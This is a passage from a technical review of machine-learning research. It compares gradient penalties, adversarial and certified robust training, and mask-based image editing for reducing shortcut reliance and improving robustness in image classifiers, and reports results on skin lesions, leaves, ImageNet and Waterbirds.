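| Ordinary training | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| IBP | 68.4% | 98.5% | 67.7% |
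| PGD plus gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 66.6% | 99.6% | 68.9% |

Compared with ordinary training, every method recognised more of the benign lesions without a patch but missed more cancers. Neither group has patches, so the mean of the two accuracies shows how well a network tells benign from malignant lesions when the shortcut is absent. This mean is 67.8% for ordinary training, 65.2% for the penalty, and between 67.8% and 70.0% for the other methods. The methods mostly made the networks more likely to classify a lesion as benign, and barely improved diagnosis.

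A network that stops treating a missing patch as evidence of cancer would behave this way. But raising the ordinary network's threshold for answering "malignant" would have the same effect without changing its reliance on the patch. Worst-group accuracy on these photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on the patch.

### Removing the patch

Heo and colleagues also tested the patches directly by filling each one in the benign photographs with a mean colour, so that it looked like skin.

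| Training method | With the patch | Patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 17.0 |
| IBP | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 16.5 |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 82.5 ± 9.5 |

A network globally robust to the patch would have stayed near 99%, and none of these did. With the patch removed, the PGD-trained network did no better on these lesions than on other benign lesions without a patch (65.4%). Heo and colleagues had suggested that networks might do well on this group because its photographs show lesions at a smaller scale and are easier to classify. The PGD result suggests that the patch was the main reason networks did well on it.

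They attribute IBP's smaller drop to PGD's failure to find the worst change. That is plausible, but the 19-point gap between the two methods is barely larger than either standard deviation. The test also omits ordinary training and the gradient penalty alone, so it does not show how much robust training reduced the dependence.

### Noise in the background of leaves

For leaves, Heo and colleagues did include the penalty in a test with large changes. They added random noise of three sizes to the background and measured worst-group accuracy:

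| Training method | Noise level 1 | Noise level 10 | Noise level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.5 ± 2.0 | 38.1 ± 4.8 | 22.0 ± 3.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1 ± 1.8 | 53.4 ± 4.3 | 34.8 ± 1.8 |
| PGD plus gradient penalty | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 60.6 ± 4.8 | 50.8 ± 2.4 |

The penalty did as well as the combination at the lowest level but was 16 points behind at the highest, a gap more than six times the larger standard deviation. This is the clearest evidence from real photographs that insensitivity at the training points protects less against larger changes in the nuisance, which fits the theory.

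The combination was far from globally robust, since it also lost 16 points between the lowest and highest levels. Heo and colleagues give no results for PGD alone, so one can't tell whether the advantage came from PGD or from combining it with the penalty.

### Relative core sensitivity

The tests on Salient ImageNet use a measure called relative core sensitivity (RCS). Let $a_C$ be the accuracy when noise covers everything except the core, and $a_S$ the accuracy when noise covers everything except the nuisance. With $\bar a$ as the mean of the two,

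$$\text{RCS} = 100 \times \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with that mean could have, so the score runs from −100 to 100. A high score means that a network loses much more accuracy when noise hides the core than when it hides the nuisance. Heo and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 for this score. They also measured accuracy with noise of standard deviation 1 on the nuisance alone, which is the third column here:

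| Training method | Accuracy, 2023 | With noise on the nuisance, 2023 | RCS, 2023 | Accuracy, 2025 | RCS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 87.5% | 47.9 | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% | 52.5 | 95.5% | 51.6 |
| Penalty on the SmoothGrad average | – | – | – | 96.4% | 53.4 |
| PGD | 93.8% | 90.2% | 58.7 | – | – |
| PGD plus gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% | 65.0 | – | – |
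| Rand-R4 | – | – | – | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | – | – | – | 99.1% | 68.5 |

The stronger noise lowered accuracy by 8.9 points with ordinary training, 6.1 with the penalty, 3.6 with PGD and 0.8 with the combination. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images by eight points in the 2023 experiments, which again suggests that it suppresses the core as well as the nuisance.

Neither paper gives standard deviations for these results, and RCS is unstable when accuracy is high. If $\bar a$ is above one half, the formula reduces to the difference between the two error counts divided by their sum. For example, a network that makes 2 errors with noise outside the core and 8 with noise outside the nuisance scores 60, but one more error with noise outside the core lowers its score to 45. The accuracies that Ghitu and colleagues report are all consistent with a test set of just 112 images, so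 a few photographs may account for much of the difference between methods.

Singla and colleagues used a far larger training set, with more than a million images. They added random noise outside the core and penalized gradients in the same region. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 12 points when noise covered everything outside the core, and by 0.6 points on clean images. But the network had trained on the same kind of noise, so the result may not carry over to a real change of scene.

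### Gradient fragility on real photographs

Ghitu and colleagues also measured certified gradient fragility (the bound on how much the input gradient can vary) for the networks trained on skin and leaves.

| Training method | Skin, nuisance | Skin, core | Leaves, nuisance | Leaves, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.42 | 0.45 | 4,011 | 4,411 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0017 | 0.002 | 4,520 | 4,657 |
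| IBP | 1.78 | 1.92 | 4,742 | 4,882 |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 2.88 | 3.06 | 1,105 | 1,223 |
| Rand-R4 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1,286 | 1,307 |
| Adv-R4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1,788 | 2,440 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 89 | 98 |

On the skin data, the penalty reduced the fragility of the nuisance about 250-fold and the fragility of the core almost as much. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had become insensitive to both. Shrinking every gradient would produce these values, and the network's average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, but low fragility alone does not prove their conclusion.

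The penalty did not have this effect on leaves, where both values were slightly higher than with ordinary training. The method therefore does not always cause flattening, which probably depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the classification loss.

Fragility also does not predict worst-group accuracy. On the skin data, IBP and Cert-R4 had higher nuisance fragility than ordinary training but also higher worst-group accuracy. On the leaf data, Cert-R4 had low fragility to the nuisance but equally low fragility to the core features, unlike on Decoy-MNIST.

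### Shortcuts that nobody masked

The ISIC masks cover only the patches, and Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the masks leave out other spurious correlations. A test that changes only the patch cannot show whether a model relies on those. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) states more generally that such tests confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it uses meaningful features instead.

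Suppressing one shortcut can increase the damage from another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues documented this in 2023 and called it a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. Ghitu and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their method, but regard it mainly as a failure to find and mask all the shortcuts.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains when it happens in a simple linear model. A cue that agreed with the label with probability $\rho$ in training makes a contribution of size $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to the score, so more reliable cues count for more. The classifier is right when the cues that agree with the label outweigh those that disagree.

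If the lesion's appearance agreed with the diagnosis 90% of the time, the patch 95% and a ruler 85%, their contributions would be 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. In photographs where the patch misleads but the lesion and ruler agree with the diagnosis, the total would be 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.73 = 0.99, so the classifier would be right. Making it ignore the ruler would lower the total to about −0.7, and it would get these photographs wrong, because the ruler, though also a shortcut, had been cancelling part of the patch's effect.

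The worst case still improves, with the total rising from about −2.5 to −0.7 when both cues mislead. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as more shortcuts are suppressed, even though particular groups can get worse. Some shortcuts can be left unmasked. Suppressing only the patch leaves a total of about 0.5 when the ruler misleads, so the classifier is right in every group with a normal-looking lesion. The theory concerns training on images edited to randomise a cue, but a gradient penalty that reduces the cue's weight to zero has the same effect in a linear model.

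### Cheaper masks

Bounding boxes are quicker to draw than exact masks. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) found that boxes can guide a network even when only 1% of the training images have them. Their loss rewards the share of positive importance scores that falls inside the box. Shrinking every score equally does not change this share, so the loss avoids one side effect of the ordinary gradient penalty. They did not compare their loss with robust training.

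A model that links images and text can also make masks from a short description such as "bird". Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, tested such masks on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image of a waterbird has a water background. Ordinary training reached 40.3% accuracy on the worst group. GALS, an earlier method that penalises input gradients outside the regions such a model selects, reached 57.2%. The same kind of penalty with more precise masks reached only 40.9%.

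Yang's own method reached 84.8% with those masks. After a period of ordinary training, it starts comparing the mask with a coarse map of the evidence for the class in the network's last convolutional layer, instead of penalising the input gradient. It still reached 76.2% with the older GALS masks, so in this experiment the choice of loss mattered more than the quality of the mask. Inverting 15% of the masks lowered the score by less than a point.

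### Editing the nuisance

Anyone with a mask can also use it to replace the nuisance in the training images. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg compared several mask-based edits with a gradient penalty and with a one-step adversarial attack on the background. Some edits replaced the background with noise or shuffled its pixels. In another, they removed the object, filled the gap with a generative model, and trained the network not to give the resulting image its original label.

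The tests used photographs from nine groups of ImageNet classes with backgrounds from another group, Waterbirds images with the usual backgrounds swapped, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. The last column gives AUC, a ranking score on which random guessing gets 50%, and the other two give accuracy.

| Training method | ImageNet, other backgrounds | Waterbirds, swapped | Wildlife, new locations |
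|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.5 ± 0.6 | 76.1 ± 0.4 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 48.5 ± 1.4 | 77.6 ± 0.9 | 72.2 ± 1.1 |
| Attack on the background | 47.9 ± 2.5 | 69.3 ± 1.5 | 71.9 ± 1.8 |
| Background replaced with noise | 53.0 ± 2.5 | 80.7 ± 0.2 | 70.9 ± 1.6 |
| Background pixels shuffled | 53.3 ± 0.7 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.9 |
| Object removed and painted over | 50.0 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 70.1 ± 2.1 |
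| Best combination | 55.5 ± 2.1 | 90.6 ± 0.0 | 74.0 ± 1.0 |

The penalty alone did little on the first two sets, where the test images contain entirely different scenes. The attack was no better, and on Waterbirds it lowered accuracy by seven points, which conflicts with PGD's success on leaves. The number of steps probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Chang and colleagues say that PGD performed about as well as their one-step attack. The kind of test may matter more, because a new scene contains misleading objects that a plain background lacks, and an attack within a limited radius may never produce anything like such a scene.

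On the wildlife photographs, the most realistic of the three tests, no method used alone did clearly better than ordinary training. The best combination on every dataset included the gradient penalty, so the penalty seems to help in combination even where it achieves little by itself.

Chang and colleagues also measured sensitivity to the background. With ordinary training, giving an ImageNet photograph a background from another class raised the predicted probability of that class by 10.1 percentage points. The increase was 9.9 points with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with painted-over objects and 6.8 with all three combined. A strong penalty did shift the network's importance scores toward the object. On Waterbirds, it gave the best match between those scores and the bird, but accuracy on swapped backgrounds fell to 72.4%, below ordinary training. A network's importance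 scores can therefore concentrate on the bird even though changing the background still changes its answer.

An automatic editor can alter the core by accident. Alavi calculates how many such errors the linear model can tolerate. In the example with the patch and the ruler, if the edits randomise only the patch, the model fails on some group once about 6% of the edited images have an altered lesion but keep the old label. If the edits also randomise the ruler, the limit rises to 50%. In Alavi's experiments on six benchmarks, training on edits made entirely by a generative model beat ordinary training on five, but did less well than training on exact edits.

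Edited images can also be used to test a finished network, however it was trained. Alavi derives a statistical guarantee from how often the network's answer changes after an edit and how often a person finds that an edit altered the core. If the answer changes for 3% of the edits and at most 10% of the edits are faulty, the error rate on correctly edited images is at most 3.3 percentage points above the ordinary error rate, plus a margin for sample size. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of edit tested, and it assumes that the system that checks edits doesn't tend to reject those that change the network's answer. Unlike an IBP certificate, it allows for occasional failures, but it can cover edits that replace the whole background.

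Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues point out in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* that medical images are hard to edit without introducing new artefacts, so they changed the features inside a trained network instead. They trained a second, small network to separate these features, found the 1% that best matched the presence of a patch, and set them to zero. This required only 25 images from each group, labelled for the diagnosis and the patch, with no masks and no retraining of the classifier. Their worst-performing group was malignant lesions with a patch, which the tests of Heo and colleagues leave out. Accuracy on this group rose from 33.5% to 74.9% in a 50-layer network, but only from 38.6% to 52.8% in AlexNet, an older and smaller network.

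## Attacks on the whole image

The largest body of evidence comparing gradient penalties with robust training comes from research on adversarial examples, which uses no masks. Every pixel may change slightly, and the classifier should still give the same answer. The small change is the nuisance, and the original image is the core. This corresponds to the masked objective of Heo and colleagues with a mask of all ones and a tiny radius.

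The usual radii are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers report a network's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unchanged test images, and its robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack.

### Early results

Early results for the gradient penalty conflicted. In 2018 Ross reported that networks trained with a penalty on the whole input gradient were at least as robust as adversarially trained ones, but his accuracy tests used gradient-sign attacks, which are weaker than today's standard attacks. A year later, Finlay and Oberman called the evidence mixed and noted that penalties had so far trailed multi-step adversarial training.

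Their own finite-difference penalty came closer. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in four ways and used the most damaging result for each image. Adversarial training used seven-step PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| PGD, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
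| PGD, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, weaker | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, stronger | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman put adversarial training's lead over the gradient penalty at about five points, based on attacks at 8/255 and a PGD network trained at 2/255. The PGD network trained at 8/255 led by nearly 13 points, though its clean accuracy was seven points lower than the penalised network's. They had no adversarially trained network to compare with on ImageNet, because multi-step training would have taken too long.

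### Gradient masking

Many researchers distrusted results like these because of gradient masking. A network masks its gradients if small, harmful changes to an image exist but the gradient at the image does not lead an attack to them. The attack then fails, and the network looks more robust than it is. Several earlier defences built on small gradients had turned out to have this flaw. A gradient penalty might have it too, since it shrinks the gradient that most attacks follow.

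Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested an ordinary 50-layer network with no defence. A ten-step PGD attack failed on 0.25% of the ImageNet photographs. The loss gradient had an average size of 0.03 on those photographs, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. A stronger set of attacks fooled the network on every photograph, so the network was not robust on the few where PGD had failed. PGD failed on them because their gradients were too small to follow.

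Researchers check for masking in several ways. One is to use an attack that computes no gradients and only compares the network's outputs on many changed images. Another is to find harmful changes on a different network and apply them to the one being tested. If these do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack must have missed some harmful changes. A third is to enlarge the radius. An unlimited attack could replace any image entirely, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack is probably failing.

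AutoAttack, the standard test, includes some of these checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, while Square Attack searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, which makes the test much stricter than PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network had 51.3% robust accuracy against 50-step PGD but only 42.4% against AutoAttack.

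AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists a network whose accuracy against AutoAttack was 71.3% but fell to 64.2% when the evaluators added image changes transferred from a related network.

### The penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two families at scale. They used a Swin transformer, an image network that applies attention within small windows of the picture. Their loss is

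$$0.8\,\ell(x, y) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right|, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{4}{255}, \quad \sigma = 0.225.$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ converts the radius to the scale of the network's input pixels. Unlike Ross and colleagues, they do not square the derivatives. Apart from an overall factor of 0.8, the loss is the first-order estimate of the worst loss within a radius of 6/255, which is 1.5 times the radius used in the test.

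Both methods trained the same kind of pretrained network for 100 passes through the data. Adversarial training used three PGD steps at a radius of 4/255. The table gives accuracy against AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

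The penalised network never trained on a changed image, yet it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. The gap grew with the radius, as the first-order theory predicts, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the adversarially trained network might have led by more at the smaller radii if it had also trained on them. Beyond 4/255 the gap widened further but stayed below ten points, while both networks' accuracy fell toward zero.

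A stronger penalty narrowed the gap a little. With weights of 0.6 and 1.4, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose to 52.5%, but clean accuracy dropped by about 1.5 percentage points.

Two checks suggest that gradient masking does not explain the result. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.6% on images with changes transferred from the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under a direct PGD attack. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points.

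The gradient of the loss vanishes once a network is confident and correct, yet a penalty on that gradient works well. This may be because the training recipe blends pairs of images and softens their labels, which discourages the network from becoming fully confident.

### Away from the clean image

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how the two networks behave as an image moves in the direction of an attack, which helps show whether a network that is insensitive at an image stays insensitive away from it. At the unchanged validation images, the two networks had nearly the same loss gradient and curvature. The average length of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training, and the average curvature was 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one.

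Along the attack, the gradient grew in both networks, but faster in the penalised one, where curvature rose sharply a short distance from the image. The penalised network had the lower loss close to the image but the higher loss further away. A separate test compared the loss at random points within 4/255 with a straight-line prediction between them. The average squared error was more than twice as large with the penalty, although both networks had errors over a hundred times smaller than the ordinary network's.

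Measurements at the unchanged images would therefore not have shown the difference between the two methods. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to clean examples. The penalty's effect carried over to new photographs, since these were validation images, but it weakened when pixel values changed by only a few steps on the 255-step scale.

Moving the penalty from clean images to attacked ones removed the deficit. One more pass through the data with this penalty raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%. Penalising the gradient at images with random noise gave only 52.0%. As with R4, controlling the gradient at points that a search had chosen helped, but the gain over adversarial training was tiny compared with the gains from combining the methods on Decoy-MNIST.

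Where the gradient is largest also matters. In both robust networks it was largest along edges, while in the ordinary network it was largest in flat areas. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align its gradient with the edges, without a term for the gradient's size, and got a robust accuracy of 35.0%. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that adversarial training also concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels. It raised a measure of this concentration from about 0.12 to 0.2, while adding weight decay to ordinary training had no effect.

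### Why the activation function matters

Most earlier work on gradient penalties used ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at each kink. Swin transformers use GeLU, a smooth alternative that multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To test whether smoothness matters, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with GeLUs or with SiLUs, which are also smooth. They briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy, then trained copies with each method for 50 passes through the data.

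| Training method | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points for models trained with the gradient penalty, but by only one point for adversarially trained models. This difference has two possible explanations, with different implications.

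The penalty may be harder to minimise in a ReLU network. Moving a kink changes the gradient abruptly, so the derivative of the penalty does not reflect that change. Alternatively, training may make the gradient small, but a small gradient may be a weaker guide to the network's behaviour at nearby points, because the slope can change as soon as a unit switches on.

The penalised ReLU network's low accuracy on unchanged photographs suggests that the problem was mainly the difficulty of minimising the penalty. If steep slopes nearby were the only problem, the network should have classified these photographs well and failed only under attack, but it got just 17% of them right. Of those, it withstood the attack on 40%, compared with 50% for the penalised GeLU network and 53% for the adversarially trained ReLU network. The comparison is imperfect, because the few photographs it got right were probably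 easy ones, but it suggests that most of the loss in accuracy came from failed training. The smooth networks' accuracy also collapsed when the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step for each parameter.

The gradient penalty can work in networks with ReLUs. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks reached 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255, though the use of finite differences, the squared norm or the easier dataset may have helped.

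The other explanation may still account for part of the gap. In the earlier example of a shortcut behind an inactive unit, $f = x_1 - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$, the nuisance gradient at $(1, 0)$ is zero. With a GeLU in place of the ReLU, it is about −0.53, so penalizing it can reduce the weight of 4. But the penalty works only near the bend. If the threshold were 3, the gradient would be just 0.05 in size, and the penalty would hardly affect a shortcut that appears when the nuisance changes a lot.

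In the masked experiments, the gradient penalty may have been at a disadvantage on the image networks that Ghitu and colleagues trained from scratch, because those networks use ReLUs. Repeating the tests with GeLUs would be an easy way to find out. Smooth units are unlikely to close the whole gap, because BERT uses GeLUs and the penalty still did much worse than Adv-R4 on the film reviews with planted words.

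The smoothest activation is not always the best one. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation bends in adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Standard GeLU and SiLU are smoother, with values of 0.8 and 0.5. They ran each setting only once. Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, not the input, so the best value for a gradient penalty could be quite different.

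### The cost of training

On the Swin transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted passes through the network and timed each batch:

| Training method | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 8 | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty therefore took 63% as long as adversarial training. It took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, in line with the earlier estimates from counting multiplications.

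The saving depends on the number of attack steps. By the same count, single-step adversarial training needs only four passes, one fewer than the penalty. But it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack but not stronger ones. This happened partway through training when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it, and the network later withstood the single-step attack on 52% of images but 100-step PGD on fewer than 10%. The penalty never caused this. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, plain single-step training at 8/255 gave 85% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

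Researchers have since found ways to prevent the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to single-step training, and none of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Its 18-layer networks had a robust accuracy of 50.4% against one strong set of attacks, compared with 50.5% for a multi-step method that takes several times as much computation. The gradient penalty has therefore lost most of its computational advantage, at least on small images.

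On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 39.6% for the penalty and 42.1% for adversarial training, with a clean accuracy eight points higher for the penalty. But their adversarially trained network was about eight points less robust than the ones just described, which also have 18 layers. With better tuning, adversarial training would probably lead by more than 2.5 points, unless the penalty also improved with tuning.

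### Training without input gradients

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, August 2026) avoids input gradients by using the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of input space. At each layer, the method takes the difference between the values after and before the ReLUs and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives one direction in logit space. The loss penalises the network if adding a random multiple of that direction to its logits would change its answer.

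Passing the same differences backwards to the input gives directions in which the network should be especially sensitive. The test network, a small convolutional network for MNIST, has seven such directions in its 784-pixel input. An attack fooled the ordinarily trained version on 28.0% of the test images. Removing these seven directions from the attack's changes to the images cut its success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

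The next table gives accuracy against AutoAttack. The radius here limits the length of the change relative to the length of the whole image.

| Relative radius | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

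The method matches three-step training up to a radius of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. These matches mean little, because at 0.02 even the undefended network loses less than one point. At larger radii the method provides real protection but falls further and further behind. Johnson and Rim attribute this to its local approximation of the network, which stops being accurate once a change switches many units on or off. The gradient penalty has the same limitation.

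Training with the method took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, about as long as training with 2.8 PGD steps and far less than the 110.5 seconds for 40 steps. Ordinary training took about 5.4 seconds, so the method takes 2.4 times as long, roughly the same as a gradient penalty. Johnson and Rim did not compare the two, so there is no evidence yet that avoiding input gradients improves on penalising them. They also do not claim that the results carry over to larger images.

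### The leaderboards

Adversarially trained networks dominate the public rankings. The top network in the April 2026 RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was trained partly on 300 million synthetic images and has a robust accuracy of 73.7%. A variant of this network with an added operation scores 75.3% against AutoAttack but 73.1% against an attack adapted to that variant.

The list has no entry for a plain gradient penalty, but it includes related methods. One that makes the loss closer to linear around each example scores 52.8%, above the 44.0% of the original multi-step adversarial training from 2018. A penalty on curvature scores 38.5% with a smaller network. A method that regularises the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input scores 0.3%, which helps explain the distrust of defences based on gradients. Since the entries differ in network size and training data, the ranking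 does not isolate the effect of the method.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys all 186 networks on the leaderboard. The most robust on ImageNet at 4/255 is a large Swin transformer, with a robust accuracy of 62.1%. The 30 ImageNet entries average 46.7%, so the penalised Swin transformer, at 51.6%, would be above average. The newest network in the survey dates from 2024, so the rankings may understate what current methods can do.

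Bunzel also found that the robust ImageNet networks have clean accuracy 8.5 points lower, on average, than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The Swin transformer lost 6.4 points with the gradient penalty and 7.0 with adversarial training, so the gradient penalty does not avoid the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

### Small changes and new backgrounds

Success at 4/255 is weak evidence of how a network will handle a replaced background. A new background that changes pixels by an average of 80 of the 255 steps moves them 20 times as far, on average, as the attack may. The penalty already trails at 4/255, and the comparison offers no reason to expect it to catch up at larger distances. But the attack results do not show how either network would respond to a new background, because an attack picks the worst change to every pixel, while a new background changes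 only some pixels and is not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

A network can also be completely robust at 4/255 while relying only on a shortcut. Suppose a classifier labels every bird over water as a waterbird. Changing each pixel by 4/255 cannot turn a forest into a lake, so the attack fails on every image with a clear background. It also fails against a classifier that looks for a coloured patch beside a lesion, because a change this small cannot add or remove a bright patch.

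Whole-image training may even favour the shortcut. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the core feature equals the label, while the shortcut is ten times larger and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Suppose the label is 1 or −1 and an attack can move every input by up to 2. The attack can reverse the core feature, so a model that relies only on that feature gets every example wrong under attack. The shortcut is 10 or −10, which the attack cannot reverse, so a model that relies only on the shortcut still gets 90% right. Robust training without a mask would therefore favour the shortcut here. A mask that limited the attack to the shortcut would protect the core feature.

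Robustness to small changes also does not make a network sort images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion using ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255, including a large Swin transformer.
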